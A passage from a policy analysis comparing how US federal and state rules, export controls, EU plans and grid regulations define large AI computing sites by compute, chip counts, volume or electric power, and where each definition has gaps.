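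None of the four topics in the Bureau's proposed list of questions was about clusters. Three repeated what the order required of model developers, and the fourth covered other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The list was open-ended, so officials could still have asked about clusters, but a cluster's owner could not tell from the rule which figures to prepare or in which numerical precision to state them.

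### The comments on the cluster test

The Bureau accepted comments in docket BIS-2024-0047 until 11 October 2024. Trade bodies wrote mostly about paperwork and did not address the 300 Gbit/s figure or the lack of a location condition. Groups worried about dangerous AI said more about hardware.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a non-profit in Berkeley, proposed adding a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. Owners would list the types and numbers of their chips, the specifications of the links between chips, total power use and any planned expansion. They would also estimate how much of the cluster's time went to training models, running finished ones and doing work unrelated to AI.

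The most useful suggestion in the docket for the cluster rule is to have owners report a list of their chips and their link specifications. The Bureau could use the list to calculate peak capacity in any format, and the specifications to judge whether two sites work as one. But only owners who had already concluded that the rule applied to them would report these details, so it would remain unclear whether the rule covers borderline clusters.

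Chaudhry (2024) proposed a way to check on those owners in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. He asked for a registry of large collections of chips that would record individual GPUs. Chip makers would report large sales, buyers would report resales, and the Bureau could compare these reports with what data centres declared. This would partly address Ansari's complaint that such schemes rely on what companies declare about themselves.

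For the registry's scope, however, Chaudhry quoted the order's definition, which requires a single datacenter and networking of over 100 Gbit/s. He didn't mention that the Bureau had proposed to change both conditions. Under the order's definition, two linked sites of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s each would stay off the registry, even though their owner would have to report them to the same agency under the proposed rule. The notice is itself confusing on this point, because the Bureau describes the order's conditions as "included" in the rule and then requests comments on updated conditions, which are the ones that appear in the regulation.

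The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a data policy think tank, argued against any compute threshold. It said that some models trained with a great deal of computation pose little threat, while models trained with less may be more capable and more dangerous. It wanted performance thresholds that would change as capabilities did. This is a serious objection to the model threshold, but it does not apply to clusters, because a cluster has no capabilities to test until somebody trains a model on it.

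MIRI conceded much of this point. It listed several ways a model can become more capable without more computation in its main training run, including fine-tuning, better tools and more computation during use. It still considered training compute the best measure available. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy likewise backed computing power as an interim threshold that should evolve.

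The Bureau and MIRI expected the threshold to move in opposite directions. The Bureau expected more companies to meet it as the technology spread, and noted that updates to the conditions might limit their number, which implies a higher threshold. MIRI expected to need a lower one, because the computation required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a cluster of 1.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 12,600 H100s, could do what a cluster at the threshold does today. The Bureau's approach is right if the aim is to monitor the few richest companies, but covering a fixed level of capability requires MIRI's, and the number of covered sites would then grow quickly.

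The trade bodies' best point was that the duties were unclear for a cluster that an owner has already reported and continues to run. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024), on behalf of computer and internet companies, raised this point, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024).

The proposed rule's wording leaves it unclear how long a cluster's owner must keep reporting. Under the order, possessing a cluster was enough to trigger the duty, but the proposed rule's trigger is "coming into possession", which happens once. Under that wording, an owner who finished a cluster in 2025 would send its seven confirmations and then nothing more. The explanatory part of the notice, however, has companies filing for as long as they meet the requirements. CCIA suggested a simple statement that the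 cluster was still in operation, which would have kept the register current at almost no cost.

CCIA and SIIA also asked for a consistent way to measure compute, and both recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Those principles cover the computation that goes into a model, so the owner of a cluster of H100s could not have used them to decide between the FP16 and FP8 speeds.

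The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 new companies would have to report, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year complying. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, the lowest average the estimate allows, since five companies would spend 1,000 hours each. The Chamber mistook the 333 hours for a maximum.

All three trade bodies thought the real burden would be heavier and asked for less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and the other two would have accepted them twice a year. The complaint is reasonable for developers, who would have had to gather test results from many teams. It is weak for owners who report only hardware, because counting chips is a small task compared with a purchase costing billions of dollars. The Center for AI Policy called the costs minimal relative to those of running a cluster.

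Both sides worried that the reported information could leak. Companies were to send their notices by ordinary email, and SIIA warned that an intruder in the Bureau's inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the separate message with its password. MIRI saw a leak as a security risk for the data centres. A list of the country's largest clusters, with their locations and guards, would be valuable to a hostile state. This risk exists with any register and grows with the amount of detail in it.

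### No final rule

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. Two months later, President Trump revoked the order the rule depended on. Three days after that, he issued another order directing agencies to review their actions under the old one and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. The Bureau never issued a final rule. It doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal either, but a proposed rule isn't binding.

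### California's version

SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, kept the order's figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10²⁰ operations per second. Like the Bureau's proposed rule, it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter. It also clarified the order's phrase "for training AI" by covering any cluster that met the other criteria and "can be used for training artificial intelligence", so a site that served finished models to customers qualified if its hardware could train one. The bill did not address sparse speeds, so it would have left owners in California with the same range of possible H100 counts as the order.

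The definition also had a different job. California did not want a register of sites. It wanted cloud companies to know who was renting enough hardware to train a "covered model", which until 2027 meant mainly a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. When a customer used that much, the operator of a cluster had to follow written procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
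- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat these checks before each further use on that scale
- keep the internet addresses and times of the customer's access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources with which the customer trained or ran models

An operator who failed to do this risked a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

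The Californian checks applied to all customers and were harder to avoid than the order's rule on foreign customers. A customer could not avoid them by splitting a training run between two linked data centres of one cloud company, because the two counted as a single cluster. But the checks depended on two thresholds, so a customer could still avoid them, however large the training run, by renting from a company whose whole linked network stayed below 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

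The bill also set no period for measuring a customer's use. A thousand H100s at full speed perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three years, so the clause, read literally, applied to anyone who rented that many for long enough, although nobody trains a leading model so slowly. An operator would probably have asked every large customer for its details at the start, which was also the only way to check "prospective" customers, as the bill required.

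SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's resources, which went further than anything in the federal proposal. MIRI wanted the Bureau to ask owners where and how they could switch off a cluster, citing a fire at a French data centre where cutting the power took three hours. California's requirement is easy to justify for a site whose operator controls the machines and harder for one that leases whole buildings to a tenant, but the bill's definition did not distinguish between them.

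### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to its criteria for covering models. He wrote that by focusing only on the most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became as dangerous or more so. He also complained that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. He raised no objection in his veto message to the cluster definition or the customer checks.

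The public campaign against the bill also focused on developers, especially their legal liability and the effect on models that anyone can download. The cluster clause was a minor issue. Newsom's reasoning, if extended, would also count against a site threshold, since 10²⁰ operations per second is a measure of size too. But his objection applies better to the bill's requirement that developers show their models were reasonably safe, because size is a poor guide to danger. Size is almost exactly the right test for the cluster clause, which only required cloud companies to know their largest customers.

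### Laws that start from the developer

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 advised combining a compute threshold with other measures. That September he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers who, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law drops SB 1047's customer checks and uses the phrase "computing cluster" only in a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud service the state would like to offer to researchers.

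New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to those that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended Act uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Neither state kept a site threshold. Illinois's SB 315 also regulates developers.

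A trigger of this kind avoids most of the problems with defining a cluster. Nobody has to decide where a site ends, which links count or whether a hall of chips is a potential cluster. A developer that rents all its hardware is covered just like one that owns it. Companies also already audit their revenue.

However, a well-funded start-up with a huge cluster and no sales has only the lighter duties, even if it trains a model as large as any other company's. A cloud company that builds a 10²¹ FLOP/s site in California or New York and rents it out does not have to report the site under these laws.

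## US export controls: computing power within a volume, and totals of chips

In October 2022, a year before Executive Order 14110, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a "supercomputer" for US export controls as a computing system with a theoretical maximum capacity of 100 or more petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) at 64-bit precision, or 200 or more at 32-bit precision, "within a 41,600 ft³ or smaller envelope". A copy of the regulations from August 2026 has the same wording.

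This definition places a duty on suppliers, not on the owner of such a machine. Suppliers need a licence to send a range of chips, computers and electronics to China if they know that the goods will go into a supercomputer there. The Bureau applies a presumption of refusal to these applications, and the usual exception for replacement parts does not apply. It expected only five extra licence applications a year from this control and a related one on chip factories, compared with 1,600 from its new controls on the chips themselves.

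### Why a volume

A volume limit serves the same purpose as two conditions in the 2023 order, the single datacenter and the fast network. Machines within 41,600 cubic feet are close enough for short, fast cables, and machines in different cities cannot fit in the same volume. With this limit, the Bureau did not have to say whether a datacenter is a building or a campus.

A note to the definition gives the example of a rack measuring 4 by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high, which fills 104 cubic feet. The envelope therefore holds 400 such racks on 6,400 square feet of floor, a little more than two tennis courts. It may include the empty floor between racks, and adjacent floors if the system has several storeys.

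The definition is in effect a test of density. Reaching 100 petaflops with 400 racks takes 250 teraflops (trillion FLOP/s) per rack. Suppose a rack of ordinary servers without AI chips provides 80 teraflops at 64 bits. An envelope filled with 400 of these racks would reach 32 petaflops, so the definition leaves out a normal cloud data centre however large it is. A 100-petaflop threshold on total capacity alone would have covered any company with 1,250 of these racks.

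The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same idea for single chips in 2023, when it added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area. It explained that without this limit, a buyer could combine many smaller chips to match a restricted one. The Bureau chose a different boundary for chip factories. Its guidance treats each building as a separate facility, even if one company owns several on the same campus.

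The definition has no threshold for network speed. The machines only have to form a "system", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as any combination of items that operate together to perform a function. In 2023 the Bureau was asked what "closely coupled" meant in a second note to the definition. It answered that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores in the same location on a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, and that it did not mean computers connected over the internet across long distances. But it also said that the note added no requirements to the main definition, and Ethernet equipment ranges from very slow to very fast. The volume limit is therefore nearly all that determines which machines count together.

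### How few AI chips meet the definition

The Bureau wrote the threshold for scientific machines, which simulate weather or nuclear explosions with 64-bit numbers. AI chips are much slower at 64-bit calculations than at 16-bit ones, but a small number of them can still reach the threshold. A system needs to meet only one of the two limits.

| Chip and format | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Limit (petaflops) | Chips needed |
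|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 64-bit | 34 | 100 | 2,942 |
| H100, 32-bit | 67 | 200 | 2,986 |
| Rubin, 64-bit | 33 | 100 | 3,031 |
| Rubin, 32-bit | 130 | 200 | 1,539 |

Reaching the threshold takes 368 servers with eight H100s each. At $400,000 per server, the price the JD Supra commentary used in 2023, they would cost about $147 million. At four servers to a rack, they would fill 92 racks, less than a quarter of the 400 that fit in the volume. Even one server in each of the 400 racks would meet the threshold, since 3,200 H100s reach 109 petaflops.

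The same 2,942 chips have a peak capacity of 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at FP16, about 3% of the order's threshold. At full speed, they would take 13 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The export definition therefore covers many sites that nobody would use to train a leading model.

The Bureau stated the precision, which avoided the largest gap in the order, but left some doubt about whether speeds in NVIDIA's TF32 format count. TF32 occupies 32 bits in memory but keeps only 19 of them. "Single-precision" normally means the standard 32-bit format, so TF32 speeds should not count. If they did, about 400 H100s or 100 Rubin GPUs would qualify as a supercomputer.

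From the H100 to the Rubin, a chip's dense FP8 speed rose almost ninefold while its 64-bit speed stayed about the same. The definition's 64-bit limit is therefore hardly easier to reach with AI chips than it was in 2022, but it has become an increasingly poor measure of a site's capacity for AI.

### Arranging a building on either side of the line

A company with 4,000 H100s in 125 racks would have a 64-bit capacity of 136 petaflops. If the racks stood together as in the Bureau's example, they would fill 13,000 cubic feet and count as a supercomputer.

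Now suppose the company puts half of them in each of two halls, 40 feet wide and 25 feet deep, at opposite ends of a building with 200 feet of offices in between. Each hall has 68 petaflops. A rectangular box containing 2,942 chips must reach from one hall into the other. The narrowest such box is about 29.5 feet wide, 250 feet long and 6.5 feet high, or about 48,000 cubic feet. The system is then outside the definition, even though the chips, and possibly the network, are the same.

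That result depends on the shape of the envelope, which the regulation does not specify. An official could draw an envelope far smaller than 41,600 cubic feet by following the racks and the cable duct between them. Under the note, the envelope "may" include empty floor space, so an official could arguably include it or leave it out. If officials can always leave it out, spreading the racks never helps an operator avoid the definition, and the volume limit matters only for systems whose racks alone exceed 41,600 cubic feet.

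Whether a cluster fits the envelope can also depend on whether its volume is measured to the top of the racks, as in the Bureau's example, or to the ceiling. Suppose the 125 racks stand evenly spaced in a single hall of 5,000 square feet with a 14-foot ceiling. The 92 racks that reach the threshold take up 3,680 square feet. Their volume is 24,000 cubic feet at rack height, which fits the envelope, and 51,500 at ceiling height, which does not.

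Cable length limits how far apart an owner can place racks to escape the definition. NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure*, a guide to planning rooms for its systems, warns that these limits rule out placing racks too far from one another. It also advises keeping adjacent space free for expansion. Spreading out the racks requires longer cables, which would probably be slower or more expensive.

Staying just below the threshold is easier. A hall with 362 eight-chip H100 servers has 98.5 petaflops, and six more servers would take it past 100. A commenter told the Bureau in 2023 that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a computer with parts from other suppliers, so a certificate about its size would soon be out of date. Another complained that the threshold was easy to reach, and that even a standard laptop could need a licence if somebody used it in a supercomputer.

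The Bureau replied that its technical parameters were clear. It did not expect suppliers to get statements from every computer user in China, only to consider what they learned in the normal course of business. It said it would also keep adding organisations to its Entity List, a register of buyers who face extra licence requirements. In 2022 it had tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations on that list, including seven national supercomputing centres. Suppliers can identify these buyers from the list without working out how much computing power they have in a given space.

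The boundary of a supercomputer was also unclear. A company asked whether a separate data storage unit counts as a component of one. The Bureau replied that it does not, because such a unit is neither a computer nor part of one, but then said that it does for the purposes of the control.

### Speed limits from the 1990s: CTP and APP

American officials were trying to define powerful computers for export control long before AI chips. In *Computers* (1994), the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, raised the threshold in its definition of "supercomputer" from 195 to 1,500 Mtops. Performance was then measured as composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

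The CTP formula counted a cluster's fastest processor in full and discounted the rest. Each further processor counted at 75 per cent if they shared memory. If they exchanged data over links, the weight fell as the number of processors grew, to at most 30 per cent beyond the 256th, and fell further if the links were slow. Two data halls joined by one low-bandwidth cable would have scored little more than a single hall. Executive Order 14110 adds up the halls' capacities in full once the cable exceeds 100 Gbit/s.

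Making the calculation realistic added paperwork, because it needed technical details that only the manufacturer had. The limits also went out of date quickly. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the government raised the licence threshold from 7,000 Mtops in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, a factor of 27. Five of the increases came between July 1999 and January 2002, about one every seven or eight months.

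In 2006 the Bureau replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP):

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed at 64 bits, in teraflops. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. Vector processors get the higher weight because, according to the Federal Register notice, vector systems were significantly more valuable for national security. A system with 100 ordinary processors of 0.02 teraflops each has an APP of 100 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6 weighted teraflops, below the first limit of 0.75. With vector processors of the same speed, its APP is 1.8, above the limit.

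Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) adds up processors only if they share memory or work together through specially designed hardware. A customer could therefore buy ordinary servers, each below the limit, and connect them with ordinary network equipment, and the resulting cluster would have no APP. Officials had accepted that they could not control such clusters. The limit still had to rise, and later revisions raised it to 70 weighted teraflops.

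Before choosing this formula, the government considered two alternatives that have since returned in AI policy. One was to count processors, and the other was to include memory or interconnect bandwidth. It rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more of the manufacturers' confidential data than CTP had.

### The AI Diffusion rule: totals by country and company

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that limited how much computing power American suppliers could send to most of the world. The rule measured that power as total processing performance (TPP). The limits applied to the total that a country or a company received, with no separate threshold for individual sites.

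The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed the limits in "advanced GPUs". Outside a group of close allies, buyers in each country could together purchase the equivalent of up to 50,000, or 100,000 if their government signed an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The rule set the basic allowance at 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, so the White House's "advanced GPU" was an H100.

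Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer per year needed no licence and did not count towards the country's total. A company that met security requirements could apply to become a "national validated end user" with its own allowance of up to 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years. The last column below gives each allowance in Rubin GPUs, each with a TPP of 140,000.

| Allowance | H100-equivalents | TPP (millions) | Rubin GPUs |
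|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a year, without a licence | 1,700 | 27 | 190 |
| One country | 50,000 | 790 | 5,600 |
| One country with an arrangement | 100,000 | 1,580 | 11,300 |
| One validated company in one country | 320,000 | 5,060 | 36,200 |

A country's basic allowance would cover about 78 racks of today's chips. The cap was meant to last until the end of 2027, so officials would have had to raise it or let it cover fewer racks with each new generation of chips.

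Companies based in the United States or an allied country could get a universal authorisation. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with two million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in a country whose own allowance was 50,000. A percentage limit doesn't need updating as chips improve, but it lets the companies with the most computing power place the most abroad.

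### What the caps counted

The cap limited new chip exports to a country, not the total computing power installed there. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exports counted against a country's allowance from 1 January 2025. Chips that had arrived earlier did not count, so a country with 30,000 H100s already installed had the same allowance as one with none. Chips from non-American suppliers outside the Bureau's jurisdiction did not count either.

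Chips bought by validated companies did not count against a country's total either. In the Bureau's example, chips that company ABC buys under an ordinary licence count against the host country's total. Once ABC becomes a validated end user, it has its own allowance, and the chips it buys from then on do not count against the country's. Three validated companies could have brought 960,000 H100-equivalents into a country with a cap of 50,000.

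This suited the rule's purpose of keeping chips with trusted owners. As a result, a country's total tracked licences and was a poor measure of the computing capacity located there.

The Bureau recognised that one party may own the data centre, another may own the servers, a third may provide physical security, and a fourth may use the machines. To settle whose chips they were, it decided that the owner of the computing hardware should apply, and should name the other parties if it could not vouch for everything itself. The Bureau could then ask those parties for written assurances. The order placed a duty on anyone who "possessed" a cluster, but had no such rule for deciding which party that was.

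### Withdrawal and successors

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* now lists the rule as defunct.

The Bureau has not removed all of the rule's text from the regulations. The conditions for data centres that want to become validated end users still refer to the list of allied countries that the rule had used for its universal authorisation. This wording appears in a copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules, checked on 26 August 2026. The remaining reference does not revive the caps.

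Limits on totals survive in a narrower form in a 2026 rule, which caps an exporter's chip shipments to China and Macau at half the volume it ships to US customers. The cap rises and falls with US shipments but does not depend on the size of the site, and it would allow a Chinese buyer to put every chip in one building.

The Commerce Department has also shifted from rationing chips to promoting exports. In a Federal Register notice, it invites consortia of AI companies to offer complete packages of American technology, which the government will then promote to allies and partners. Exporting the most advanced chips to many countries still requires an ordinary licence, so officials can consider the size of an order case by case even without a published cap.

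### The European gigafactories and the raw chip count

The European Union describes large AI sites by unweighted chip counts. In 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 of the most advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as its existing "AI factories".

The number is a target for public funding, so an error in it does little harm. A promoter whose site has 90,000 chips can argue its case, and owners face no penalty for having too many. The Commission can interpret "most advanced" according to the year in which a promoter applies, which keeps the target current, but the phrase would be much too vague for a licensing rule.

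The table compares a raw count with two weighted counts for three possible sites. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and the Rubin in 2026.

| Site | Raw count | H100-equivalents by FP16 | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 Rubin GPUs | 100,000 | 404,000 | 885,000 |
| 25,000 Rubin GPUs | 25,000 | 101,000 | 221,000 |

A law that covered sites with at least 100,000 chips would leave out the last site, although it is as fast as the first at FP16 and more than twice as fast at FP8. The owner of the older, slower machine would have to report, and operators would have a reason to replace old chips with fewer new ones. If a site mixed chip generations, the raw count would give almost no information about its capacity.

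The one strength of a raw chip count is that an inspector can do it by walking through the hall with a list of serial numbers. But people can disagree about what counts as one chip. A Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon in one package. NVIDIA announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting the pieces, and now sells it as the NVL72, counting the packages. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, and it would be one chip in a raw count. The US government ran into similar problems in 2006 when it considered counting processors.

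Weighting by TPP avoids most of these arguments, because splitting or merging chips does not change the total, but TPP measures only arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368 and counts as 0.15 of an H100. Its memory runs at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model. A weighted limit would allow almost seven H20s for each H100, so it would restrict running models much less than training them.

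A weighted count is the better choice for a law on sites, with the formula written into the law. The list of chips that MIRI wanted owners to report would still be useful, because an inspector could compare it with the machines.

### Totals and single sites

A total per owner or per country does not reflect how the chips are arranged. A country allowed 50,000 H100s could put them all in one hall, or put 1,000 in each of 50 halls in different towns. The single hall would have a 64-bit capacity of 1,700 petaflops, 17 times the supercomputer threshold, while each small hall would have 34 petaflops, well below it. Only the single hall could readily train a large model, but the Diffusion rule would have counted both arrangements as 790 million TPP.

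A regulator who wants to inspect, guard or switch off large machines needs to know where they are. A total chip count does not include the chips' location or the speed of the links between them.

On the other hand, a rule based on an owner's total chips covers companies that build many sites below a threshold. A company with 20 separate sites of 5,000 H100s would have 100,000 chips, but no site would come near 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the links between the sites were slow, neither the order nor the Bureau's 2024 proposal would have required a report. Such a company could serve finished models to a very large number of customers, or later move its chips into one building. A per-site threshold low enough to cover these sites would also cover many universities and hospitals.

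Counting total chips also removes the advantage of building just below a threshold, because splitting a site in two, moving racks apart or leaving a link slow doesn't change the total. The owner's only remaining way around the limit is to divide the ownership. For that reason, the Diffusion rule took into account the location of an applicant's ultimate parent, and a total per owner would similarly have to include the chips of all affiliated companies.

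Rented chips are harder to handle because the Bureau counted chips toward the total of the party that owned them. If a customer rented 20,000 H100s from each of five cloud companies, none of those chips counted toward its own total, although it controlled as much computing power as the 20-site company. A commenter on the supercomputer control had raised the same problem, noting that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, including the United States. The Bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate such use.

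## Electric power: the 100-megawatt project and other load thresholds

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that measures AI sites by their electricity demand instead of their chips. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of "new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Load means electricity demand, and inference means running a finished model.

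The order offers help to owners and places no duties on them. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to launch financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It also directed other agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits, and to make federal land available. The order revoked Executive Order 14141, an earlier order on AI infrastructure.

A data centre project gets this help as a "Qualifying Project" if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. These tests add almost no further restriction for data centres, because a site must already need more than 100 megawatts to be a Data Center Project. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how this research institute estimates the size of AI sites, puts the typical cost at $30 billion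 per gigawatt. At that price, 100 megawatts cost $3 billion, and $500 million would buy only 17 megawatts.

A 90-megawatt data centre does not meet the definition even if it costs $2.7 billion. A secretary cannot include it by designation, because that power covers only projects that already meet the definition.

### New load, dedicated load and one facility

The word "new" means that the threshold counts added load rather than total load. A company that plans 101 megawatts on an empty site meets it, but one that adds 90 megawatts to a 300-megawatt site does not. Replacing old chips with faster ones that draw the same total power does not meet it either, although the site's computing capacity may rise several times over. The order sets no period for counting new load, so if an owner adds 60 megawatts this year and 60 the next, the result depends on whether officials treat the additions as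 one project or two.

"Dedicated to AI" narrows the count further. If a building draws 130 megawatts and 40 of them serve ordinary websites and databases, only 90 are for AI. The text does not specify whether cooling counts, or how to divide its power between the two uses. "Load" normally means everything the site draws, so it is better read as facility power. "AI" probably applies to all four uses in the list, but if it applied only to "inference", a supercomputer for weather simulation would count too.

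The order does not define "facility", which could mean a building or a campus. This matters less for the largest sites than it did under the 2023 order. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI use, Epoch AI estimates about 147 megawatts per building, so each building passes the threshold alone. The definition does matter for a company with two neighbouring 60-megawatt buildings, which pass the threshold only if they are counted together. In its own database, Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. A statute could adopt that rule but would need to set a fixed distance.

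Sponsors want to meet the definition because it makes their projects eligible for benefits. A sponsor with two 60-megawatt buildings will call them one facility, include the power used for cooling and describe the whole load as AI. Officials can ask for evidence and deny benefits to a sponsor who refuses to provide it.

Under a licence or an ownership rule, the same owner would argue the opposite on every point, claiming that the two buildings are separate facilities, that cooling does not count, and that part of the load serves ordinary cloud customers. The state would then have to prove otherwise. Copying the July 2025 wording into a licensing law would therefore produce a much weaker definition than the one officials apply today. A licensing law should instead count total load, including cooling and any power generated on site, and add together nearby buildings under common control.

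### Other thresholds in megawatts

Most other megawatt thresholds come from laws about the electricity grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers customers who request a new or expanded grid connection where the total load at a single site would exceed 75 megawatts. The state's utility commission may lower this threshold but not raise it. Covered customers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose their backup generators and whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas.

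The Texas act also requires utilities to have a procedure, including any necessary equipment, for cutting power to large customers that connect after 2025 if the grid operator has to shed load. The act allows this only to protect the grid, but a regulator would need much the same equipment to switch off an AI cluster.

The federal definition is less settled. In October 2025 the Department of Energy proposed national rules for connecting large loads, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) describes as generally those above 20 megawatts. FERC, which regulates transmission between states, then suggested a higher figure to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), a large load is:

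- a new commercial or industrial customer
- at a single site behind one or more points of connection
- with a peak load of 50 megawatts or more
- connected at more than 69 kilovolts
- not sharing its connection with a power station.

Commenters had proposed thresholds from 20 to 100 megawatts. The Illinois attorney general supported 20 or 50, and the utility DTE recommended 50 to 100. FERC wrote that the right threshold depends on the characteristics of the transmission system. Each grid operator may propose its own, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the major operators filed their proposals on 16 November.

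FERC's reference to "one or more points of interconnection" prevents an owner from getting a site under the threshold by splitting its load between two grid connections. But the condition on power stations excludes any data centre that draws its power from a plant next door. That exclusion makes sense for FERC, which deals with those sites in a separate proceeding, but a register of AI sites that copied the definition would miss them.

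Bills that would stop construction use lower figures. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it has a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and its design allows for either 20 kilowatts of power to a single server rack or liquid cooling of the hardware.

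The physical test is easy to check on a visit and is a good proxy for AI hardware. Two H100 servers in one rack draw just over 20 kilowatts, and a Rubin rack draws about 180. But one such rack would be enough to classify an ordinary 25-megawatt cloud centre as an AI data centre. A cryptocurrency mine that submerges its machines in liquid would also qualify. The bill covers "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control, and "otherwise connected" could mean linked by a road, a power line or an optical fibre. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

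Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that New York Governor Hochul stopped new permits for up to a year for data centres using 50 megawatts or more. A bill that the state's legislature had passed a month earlier targets those above 20 megawatts. Maine's legislature also chose 20 megawatts for a moratorium, which the governor vetoed in April. Before the veto, IT Brew's *Maine’s data center moratorium suspends large projects* (2026) quoted the bill's sponsor as saying that the only project under development in the state could go ahead "within the 20-mw limit". A developer can stay below a threshold this simple by ordering a smaller connection.

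| Text | Threshold (megawatts) | Which load counts | AI only? | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of July 2025 | More than 100 | New load | Yes | Benefits |
| Texas S.B. 6 | More than 75 | Total at the site | No | Fees, disclosure, power cuts |
| FERC's suggestion | 50 or more | Peak load of a new customer | No | Rules for connection |
| New York moratorium | 50 or more | Power the data centre uses | No | No new permits |
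| Senate bill | More than 20, plus rack or cooling test | Rated capacity or peak load | Yes | No building or upgrading |

Suppose a company runs a 60-megawatt data centre for ordinary cloud services and wants to add 50 megawatts for AI, with liquid cooling. The new load is too small to qualify under the July 2025 order. FERC's suggestion doesn't cover the expansion either, because the customer is not new. Texas would count the combined load of 110 megawatts and apply its standards, and the Senate bill would forbid the expansion.

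### From chips to megawatts

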